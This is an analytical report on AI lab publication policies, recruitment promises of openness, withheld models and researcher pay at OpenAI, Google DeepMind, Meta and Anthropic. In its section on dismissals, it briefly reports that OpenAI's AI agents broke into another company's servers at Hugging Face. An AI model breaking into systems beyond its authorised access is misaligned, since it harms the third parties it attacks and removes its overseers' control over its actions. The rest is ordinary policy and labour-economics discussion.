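It is much less clear whether releasing code or weights leads to more citations. It plausibly does, since other researchers can more easily build on the work or compare their methods with it, and would then cite the paper. But authors are probably also more willing to release code when the paper is good, and well-staffed groups have more time to prepare it. Simply comparing citations of papers with and without code would therefore overstate the effect of release.

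A better study would look for cases where something other than the paper's quality decided whether the code was released. For example, it could follow a company's papers before and after a change in its release policy, and compare them with papers on similar topics from elsewhere.

*Position* measured attention to code rather than citations to the paper. The most acknowledged 20% of code repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements, or nearly 18 times as many per repository as the rest. If code affects citations as unevenly, most authors lose few citations by withholding it, but the author of a method that many people want to use could lose many. A voice-cloning method that works unusually well may be one such method.

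### A checklist for a withheld voice model

Suppose the researcher submits her voice-cloning work to the NeurIPS main track as a new model. She describes the design in full but keeps the code and weights private. Registered researchers can use the model through a website, but only to generate speech in the voices of people who have consented. She trained it on public recordings, then paid listeners to judge the results. Her answers might be as follows.

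| Question | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Yes | The abstract claims only what the tests support. |
| 2. Limitations | Yes | The paper admits that outsiders can't inspect the weights. |
| 3. Theory and proofs | Not applicable | The paper has no theoretical results. |
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | The paper describes the design, and registered researchers can test the model. |
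| 5. Open data and code | No | The recordings are public, but the code would help people copy voices without consent. |
| 6. Experimental details | Yes | An appendix lists the training settings. |
| 7. Statistical significance | Yes | The results include error bars. |
| 8. Computing resources | Yes | The paper gives the hardware and training time. |
| 9. Code of ethics | Yes | The work follows the code. |
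| 10. Broader impacts | Yes | The paper discusses translation, fraud and impersonation. |
| 11. Safeguards | Yes | The weights stay private, and the website limits users and voices. |
| 12. Existing assets | Yes | The paper credits the recordings and states their licences. |
| 13. New assets | Not applicable | She releases no data, code or model files. |
| 14. Human participants | Yes | An appendix gives the listeners' instructions and pay. |
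| 15. Ethics board approval | Yes | Her university's board approved the listening test. |
| 16. Use of language models | Not applicable | They played no important part in the method. |

She can't answer "not applicable" to question 11, because that would mean the paper poses no such risk. She also has to word her justifications carefully. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the accepted paper, so a detailed account of how the code could be used for fraud might help someone commit it.

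Reviewers are most likely to dispute her "yes" to question 4. She can easily defend it if she describes the whole design, but a skilled reader could then rebuild the model. If she leaves out the step that lets the model work from a short recording, she has to rely on the website, where reviewers could confirm that the model copies voices but not that the missing step is the reason. If she had presented the step as a new algorithm, she would probably have to answer "no".

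Authors who offer access to a model through a website instead of releasing its weights must let reviewers use it without revealing who they are. The authors therefore can't vet reviewers as they would other users, and might have to give them a shared login. Someone also has to pay for the computing and approve new users for as long as other researchers want to check the paper. A company that already sells access to its models can do this at little extra cost, but a doctoral student may find it easier to release the weights.

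## What did AI labs promise recruits about publishing?

Companies usually decide whether their researchers' results are published, so recruits who want to keep publishing need to know what a company will allow before they sign. In the 2010s, several leading AI labs told recruits that they could publish. Apple's head of AI research said publicly that the aim was to attract talent. OpenAI's founders gave much the same reason in private emails, where they also said they expected to become less open later.

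### Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI

Facebook opened its AI research lab in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, the following month. Both labs showed their openness mainly by publishing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it as preprints, but only sometimes released the code. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, observed that the companies' commercial interests ultimately guided the research, even when the results were published.

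When OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, it promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world (launch statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, Conn 2015). OpenAI didn't give researchers a right to publish or explain who would decide if a researcher and the lab disagreed.

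*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders wrote the statement with recruits in mind. Three days before the launch, Elon Musk told his co-chair, Sam Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wanted the message to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He was already sending offers that included paid trips to conferences where staff presented their work.

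Musk admitted in his draft that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. In the published version, OpenAI warned instead that the work was difficult. Altman had also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted employment contracts to mention this rule. OpenAI only hinted at such a limit in the launch statement, saying it hoped AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". It is unclear whether the contracts included the clause.

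### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to object to OpenAI's praise of open-source AI. He warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, according to the court document published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). He linked to the essay "Should AI Be Open?" Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues.

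Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of the criticism. The essay considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as its work advanced. He took the "Open" in the lab's name as a promise that everyone would share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. But he added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed.

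Attracting staff may not have been OpenAI's only reason for openness. Sutskever was answering a particular objection in a few lines, and other founders gave other reasons. In a reply he drafted to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman called giving away research the best way to benefit the world in the short term. He added that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

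OpenAI also told the public about this exception on an early mission page, written when it had 60 research and engineering staff. It promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. A recruit who read the page would have known that her work might become too dangerous to publish, but not that the research director saw full openness as a recruitment strategy for the short or medium term. She would also have had reason to think that OpenAI wouldn't withhold her work for commercial reasons, which matters for judging later restrictions.

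Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had broken their commitment to keep the lab a non-profit. In its public response, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk had never expected it to release everything. The quotation in the response's main text ends just before the words about recruitment.

On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits might not have helped researchers much, because the case concerned OpenAI's non-profit structure and the money donated to it, not what OpenAI owed the people it had hired.

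### Apple's change of policy

Apple banned its AI researchers from publishing so that it could keep possible product features secret. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban hurt Apple's ability to attract talent and made some people doubt that it was at the forefront of AI.

In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, announced at the NeurIPS conference that Apple would start publishing its AI research. The goal was to attract and retain leading researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Business Insider pointed out that Apple's competitors Google and Facebook already let employees publish. Apple's first AI paper appeared before the end of the month.

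Apple kept control over what its researchers published. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) noted that the company would share only what it considered safe to disclose, which probably meant commercially safe. New recruits could expect to publish some papers, but Apple might withhold their best work.

### What permission to publish is worth in salary

In economics, a compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a job feature they value, or receives for going without it. If researchers value publishing, a company that lets them publish should be able to hire the same person for less than one that doesn't.

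This is hard to see in ordinary salary data because companies that allow publication may also attract better researchers. The hypothetical offers below show the problem.

| | Job that allows papers | Job that forbids papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger researcher | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Weaker researcher | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Suppose two researchers would each have to accept 25% less pay to work at a company that lets them publish. The stronger one takes a job that allows papers, for $300,000, and the weaker one takes a job that forbids them, for $200,000. Someone comparing their salaries might conclude that permission to publish raises pay by half.

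The economist Scott Stern avoided this mistake in a 2004 study of whether scientists accept lower pay to do science. He collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before choosing a job, and compared the offers each person got. Jobs that gave scientists more freedom to do and publish science paid less, and economists usually put the discount at about a quarter. The result held when he left out university jobs, which often pay less for other reasons. It depended on comparing offers to the same person, as the invented example suggests it would.

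Stern's figure is an average, and later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists tended to value it more and to demand more pay to give it up. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some were unwilling to give up publishing even for higher pay.

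A secretive company can therefore hire people who don't care about papers without paying them extra, but its staff may be less able. Sauermann and Roach suggest that at a company that allows publishing, a scientist who accepts lower pay because she wants to contribute to public knowledge may stay content with it, but one who publishes to improve her prospects may later ask for a raise or use her papers to get a job elsewhere.

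These studies cover other fields, and the surveys record what people say they would accept rather than their actual choices. For AI there are only scattered figures, some from an email Brockman sent in February 2016 while OpenAI was deciding what to pay. The table also shows whether each company let its researchers publish at the time.

| Employer | Pay or offer | Papers allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new recruits | $175,000 salary and $125,000 target bonus | Yes |
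| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 salary and shares in start-ups | Yes |
| DeepMind, offer to John Schulman | $250,000 in total | Yes |
| Google, Ian Goodfellow's pay | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares | Yes |
| Facebook, Andrew Tulloch's pay | $800,000, much of it in shares | Yes |
| Facebook, spoken offer to Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million | Yes |
| Apple, typical offer | $550,000 in cash, probably with shares | No |

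OpenAI's new recruits got about 45% less cash than Apple was offering, even if they received their full target bonus. But Brockman thought nobody good was accepting Apple's offers. This fits the idea that researchers wanted a lot of money to accept secrecy, though he was recruiting against Apple and may have underrated its appeal.

OpenAI paid much less than Google and Facebook, which also let researchers publish. Zaremba joined OpenAI's founding team although Facebook had mentioned a far larger sum. He could have published at either place, so the right to publish can't be why he gave up that money. He may have been attracted by the mission, his colleagues or the chance to help start a lab. Schulman gave up little or nothing in salary, because DeepMind had offered him less than OpenAI ended up paying. A promise to let researchers publish can justify lower pay only when the other employer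 forbids publishing.

### Bostrom on openness and talent

Bostrom argues that the promise should appeal most to the people labs most want to hire. Programmers contribute to free software partly to show their skill, which can raise their market value. AI researchers likewise prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, because this builds their reputation among peers and future employers. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain, since few people yet know how good they are. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about scientific progress.

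This argument applies to a narrower kind of openness than Bostrom examines in most of his paper, where openness also includes releasing code and sharing new ideas as soon as possible. To show her skill, a researcher needs a convincing paper with her name on it, but she may not need to release the model. Her employer can also patent the method, since Bostrom counts only trade secrecy as an obstacle to recruitment.

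He also leaves recruitment out of his conclusions, because it is a private benefit to the lab and he is asking whether openness is good for the world. He worries that if every developer has the same algorithms, the race to build advanced AI will be closer and the leader will find it harder to pause for safety work. Openness could therefore help a lab recruit excellent staff while making everyone less safe.

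Bostrom considers a lab that shares its work at first and stops when the work becomes dangerous, much as Sutskever proposed. This might bring the early benefits of openness without the later harms. But he points out that a lab that can reverse its policy has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. A promise to recruits that they can publish has the same weakness if the lab can reverse it.

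Suppose the stronger researcher in the invented example joins the open company for four years and gives up $100,000 a year. If the company stops allowing papers after two years and leaves her salary unchanged, she has given up $400,000 for two years of publishing. If she had seen an even chance of this from the start, she could have expected three years of publishing on average, and should have given up at most $75,000 a year. She could leave when the policy changed, but she couldn't take her unpublished results with her, and the last two years of her record would look empty to other employers.

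### DeepSeek's case for openness

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that releases its models openly, made a similar argument in a July 2024 interview. Asked how he could protect his business if competitors were free to copy its innovations, he answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection and that the company's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company loses nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, and that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he adds that openness gives a company a "cultural attraction". In the version published by MR Online, he says more directly that giving back "attracts talent".

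Liang described his staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. They were the kind of people Bostrom had in mind. Such people have short track records, so a widely read paper can help them a lot.

DeepSeek has kept its promise longer than many labs. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that by August 2026 it had released all its models since R1, which made it famous in early 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use them. Liang also offers recruits other attractions. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with investors, required tasks should take up no more than half of researchers' time, and researchers rarely work overtime. He also discourages glorifying individual researchers and prefers to credit teamwork. Openness at DeepSeek may therefore appeal more to people who want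 others to use their work than to people who want to become famous for it.

### Did the promises bring in researchers?

Musk, Salakhutdinov and Liang all believed openness would help them recruit, but their statements are evidence only of what they intended. There is good evidence that other companies behaved as if they believed it too. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed compared 200 million American job advertisements with 1.1 million publications. When companies tried to recruit more AI staff, they published more AI papers, mainly in the areas where they were hiring. To test whether recruitment caused the increase in publishing, he used differences in companies' exposure to AI, which should affect their need for staff but not their publications directly.

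Ahmed also found that companies limited their losses from publishing by choosing less commercially valuable papers. A company that sells speech software might let the researcher with the voice-cloning method publish her minor results but keep the method secret. Her publication record would then lack the result most likely to impress another employer. The method is also dangerous, but the company would have withheld it only because it was commercially valuable.

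Job advertisements show that companies wanted staff, but they don't show that the papers persuaded anyone to join. OpenAI recruited well, but it relied on pay as well as its principles. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. He reported that the team felt great and was ready to turn the offers down, but the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to ignore other offers. Goodfellow, whom Brockman was then trying to hire from Google, joined in 2016 and returned to Google the following year.

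Apple's change of policy would be a better test. An economist could compare the share of new AI PhDs who joined Apple before and after December 2016 with the shares who joined Google and Facebook, whose policies didn't change that month. If the promise of publishing attracted recruits, Apple's share should have risen, especially among graduates with strong publication records. The economist would still have to account for other changes at Apple, such as the arrival of Salakhutdinov, whose reputation could have attracted people under any policy.

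Researchers moved into industry while many of the largest technology companies encouraged publishing, but this doesn't show that the chance to publish attracted them, because higher pay could explain much of the movement. Akcigit and colleagues found that the pay advantage of the top industry scientists over comparable academics grew fivefold after 2001.

Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after researchers joined a top technology company, their output of papers had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track posts. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. Part of it may reflect a burst of papers that researchers wrote to get hired, and some researchers may have preferred to build products. Those who joined companies also produced more AI papers that ranked among the most cited, so the jobs may have suited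 people who wanted a few influential papers better than people who needed a long list.

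## How did publication rules change as the labs became commercial?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all became more secretive about their research between 2023 and 2025, after ChatGPT showed how much money AI could make. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research but keeps its training methods private. None of the four companies seems to have published its full rules for approving papers, so outsiders learn about them mainly from current and former staff, who may be more likely to speak up if they dislike the rules.

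| Company and date | Who decides | What the rule covers | How long | Company's reason or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research division, February 2023 | Its head, Jeff Dean, announced the rule | Research that might become a product | Until the product exists | Rivals were learning from its papers |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | The company, by an unknown process | How it built its model GPT-4 | No end date | Competition and safety |
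| Google DeepMind, reported in April 2025 | Several approvers, including management | Mainly strategic work on generative AI | Up to six months, sometimes for good | It still publishes hundreds of papers a year |
| Meta's FAIR lab, 2025 | Additional reviewers | FAIR's research | Unknown | A public reply is hard to find |
| Anthropic, as a recruit described it in 2025 | Unknown | Model training and product work | No end date | Safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage |

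### Google and OpenAI in 2023

For years Jeff Dean ran Google's AI research much like a university department, and its staff published nearly 500 studies from 2019 to early 2023. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he told them they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to two people who knew about the meeting. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* carries this account from the Washington Post. Dean had some grounds for complaint, since Google researchers had invented and published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on.

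Under this rule, the publication date has nothing to do with safety. If the researcher with the voice-cloning method had worked for Dean, she could have published once Google launched a product that used it, even if banks hadn't yet improved their fraud checks. If Google never built such a product, she might have had to withhold the method even after the banks were ready.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, described GPT-4's test results at length but omitted its architecture, size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but didn't say which reason applied to which details. Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason for now, though he expected safety to matter more later. In his 2016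 email, he had expected OpenAI to become less open because of safety.

The competitive and safety reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's architecture are hard to separate. Someone without a data centre could do little with these details, so they were most useful to companies that could afford to train a rival model. But some of those companies might have been careless, so helping them could also have been a safety problem.

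OpenAI had given only a safety reason when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the fully trained model, the training code and the full dataset, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that computer security researchers who practise responsible disclosure keep a flaw private until someone has fixed it and then publish, whereas OpenAI had announced no date or plan for a final release. OpenAI did release the full model later that year, but it set no date for releasing the missing details of GPT-4.

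Such secrecy has since become normal for the largest models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its annual AI report, finds that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

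Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023, and the combined lab became responsible for Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

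According to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, DeepMind researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish. Management could embargo strategic papers on generative AI for up to six months, and it refused to release some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists sensitive information about Gemini and unflattering comparisons with competitors among the reasons for refusal. One anonymous researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer".

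Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems, had already complained under his own name in March, when he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult, and that he had managed to write his recent ones only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He thought research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal briefs. He blamed the lab's leaders and praised his immediate managers.

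Carlini chose not to describe particular disputes, so his account can't confirm the six-month embargo. It does show that the approval process had tightened before the Financial Times story and affected security research as well as work on Gemini. An experienced researcher could sometimes push a paper through anyway, but a new recruit would probably have found that much harder.

A researcher told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile to OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models among the work that the lab held back. But a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab doesn't block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time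 to fix the problem. If the researcher's account is accurate, the lab withheld information that ChatGPT's users might have wanted, but outsiders can't tell who is right without the paper or its review history.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said it remained committed to advancing AI research and still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens Research Release Amid AI Competition*. This is consistent with the scientists' complaints, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers on robotics, biology and mathematics while delaying the few that competitors most want to read.

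Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and over 2 million researchers have used it. However, the reported embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI, so it might well not have covered a protein model.

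A six-month embargo carries the same risks for a researcher as choosing to delay publication for six months, except that she has no say in it. She would lose less if the lab let her submit the paper for confidential review during the embargo, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether the lab allows this.

### Extra review at Meta

In 2025 Meta added another review that researchers at Yann LeCun's lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), had to pass before publishing, two people told The Information. Six people said some members of the lab saw this as a new limit on their freedom to share research. Meta was reorganising its AI work at the time and wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time on publications that could help competitors.

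LeCun was so unhappy about the changes that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. But he had other reasons to be dissatisfied. Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs, and LeCun rejected the language models that most of the industry was working on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

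It is unclear how strict Meta's review has been in practice, because nobody seems to have reported how long it takes, who carries it out or how many papers it has stopped. An additional reviewer would be a nuisance if they approved nearly everything within a week, but could make authors miss a conference if they were able to hold papers for months.

### What Anthropic publishes and keeps private

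The clearest description of Anthropic's policy also comes from Carlini, who moved there from Google DeepMind. Before accepting the job, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at every level of the company. He concluded that Anthropic doesn't publish its work on training the best models or designing products because it doesn't consider that work research. It does consider safety work research, and publishes it because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe and everyone needs to know.

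Carlini was describing a company he was about to join, and he admitted that someone less well known might not have received the same assurances. Still, his account fits what Anthropic does. It has published many papers on the safety of its models, and Stanford HAI names it among the companies that no longer disclose how they trained some of their largest models.

Safety work is also hard to separate from product work, because training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, observe that this kind of research helped bring both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. Anthropic therefore has to decide which parts of such a method to publish, and it could favour its own interests without breaking its policy. It also makes exceptions when publication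 could be dangerous, as in December 2026, when it withheld its cryptographic methods.

### What paper counts show

Strauss and colleagues counted the papers on generative AI that large companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

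| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Meta's total is too low because the study did not collect papers from Meta's website. Most of the data came from OpenAlex, which contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those from Anthropic's website.

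They found some evidence that output fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. The timing fits Dean's new rule and the merger. But many of the lab's researchers were also working on Gemini by then, and people building a product write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing. The count can't separate these causes. It also ends in March 2025, and no comparable count by lab seems to cover the time since, so the effects of Meta's review are unknown.

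Even a complete count of a lab's published papers would be a poor measure of an embargo. Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and publishes each one immediately. In January it starts holding every new paper for six months. That year it publishes only the 50 papers it finished by the end of June. The next year it publishes 100 again, although each still appears six months late, so an outsider who looks only at the totals might think the lab had relaxed its rules. If the lab embargoes only a fifth of its papers, the total falls to 90 for one year and then recovers, and outsiders could easily miss the dip.

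Publication counts also don't show what authors leave out. A report on a new model that omits the architecture and training data counts the same as one that explains everything. To detect such withholding, someone would have to read each paper and record whether another lab could reproduce the main result from it.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and that of the French company Mistral by 37, while IBM and a smaller company, Writer, improved significantly. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index dropped from 74% to 30%. These scores cover models, not papers, but they suggest that a lab can publish as many papers as before while outsiders learn less about its main products.

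### Contracts and dismissals

A lab can also restrict its researchers through their contracts. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting against a clause that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. This is a non-disparagement clause, although the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls it a non-disclosure agreement. A non-disclosure agreement protects confidential information, whereas a non-disparagement clause can also stop someone from repeating public information that makes the company look bad. The clause might therefore discourage a former employee from publishing a study in which Gemini performs worse than its rivals, even if the study used only the public version.

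Two researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, which prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then took part in a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

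Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and that it didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has started to drop the restriction from new contracts but hasn't changed existing ones. One employee thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people. British law voids any contract term that prevents a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. But most research papers wouldn't count as such a disclosure, so a cautious researcher might still want a written release from the clause.

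A dispute arose at OpenAI over what safety researchers had told people outside the company. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI publicly defended dismissing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A week earlier, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had reported three dismissals at OpenAI for mishandling sensitive information, apparently the same ones.

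*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers disagree with OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

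OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether it was dangerous, commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing. The three fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That seems plausible whatever the truth about the investigation, because people who don't know what they can safely say have reason to say less. Frontier labs are much more relaxed about opinions. Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let star researchers celebrate their successes and attack rivals on X.

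### Do the labs withhold what is dangerous or what is valuable?

If labs withheld work mainly because it was dangerous, they would publish harmless results even when competitors could profit from them. If their reasons were mainly commercial, they would publish dangerous results that had little effect on their business. The next table applies this test to the publicly documented cases, using rough judgements of harm and commercial cost.

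| Work held back | Could it help someone do harm? | Would releasing it hurt the company? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full model (OpenAI, 2019) | Possibly | Hardly |
| Details of GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Possibly, through a careless developer | Yes, by helping competitors |
| Research awaiting a product (Google, 2023) | Mostly not | Yes, by helping competitors |
| Sensitive information about Gemini (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Sometimes | Yes, by helping competitors |
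| Papers in which Gemini compares badly (Google DeepMind, 2025) | No | Yes, by harming its reputation |
| A paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses (Google DeepMind, disputed) | Yes, until OpenAI fixed them | Perhaps, by provoking a rival |
| Training methods (Anthropic) | Possibly | Yes, by helping competitors |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes | No, it could have sold access more widely |
| Cryptographic methods (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) | Yes | Hardly |

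Safety can't explain why Google DeepMind held back papers that make Gemini look bad, because they would give a criminal nothing useful. Dean's rule is nearly as clear a case, because he tied publication to the launch of a product. By contrast, Anthropic gave up revenue when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and neither company had an obvious commercial reason to hide an attack on other people's cryptography. Danger is a good explanation in those cases, though caution may also have improved the companies' reputations.

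On this evidence, the labs' standing rules for papers mostly protect commercial interests. Labs have cited danger mainly in decisions about a particular model or discovery. The rules may therefore let a researcher publish a dangerous finding that has no commercial value, but stop a colleague from publishing a harmless way to train models more cheaply.

The topics that companies write about offer weaker evidence. In the count by Strauss and colleagues, universities produced about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one that companies produced. On misinformation and related abuses such as phishing, the ratio was nearly 7 to 1. Companies may be suppressing research that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, or they may not be doing that research. They published almost as many papers as universities on factual errors and coding mistakes, which can also embarrass them. Customers complain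 about those errors, so companies have a reason to study them and may gain from showing progress.

The list of cases is probably biased towards commercial secrecy. Researchers who think their employer blocked a paper for selfish reasons have a reason to complain to a journalist. If a lab and its researchers agree that a result is too dangerous to publish, nobody has a reason to complain, and the public may never learn of it.

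## Has pay replaced publication credit at the frontier labs?

Frontier labs give their researchers less freedom to publish than they did ten years ago but pay them far more, with much of that pay in shares. For someone choosing between a lab and a university, the money now probably outweighs the papers they would be unable to publish. Pay matters less in a choice between two labs that offer similar amounts, and students and academics don't receive lab pay.

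### What the labs pay

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. It spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $107,000 per employee per month, or roughly $1.3 million a year. Most of the recent growth in compensation came from shares. In the first half of 2026, stock awards cost Anthropic $1.9 billion more than a year earlier, while cash pay rose by only $510 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*).

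These costs understate what many employees gained, because accountants generally value an award when the company grants it. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning to let some staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* that the IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

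EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that employees' awards were worth an average of $43.9 million each at the IPO price, though hardly anyone holds that amount. More than a third of the shares belonged to awards that had not vested, meaning that the employees hadn't yet worked long enough to receive them. The total also ignores taxes and the cost of exercising options, and early staff hold a large part of it. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. If the 2,800 all still work there, the median employee has around $10 million.

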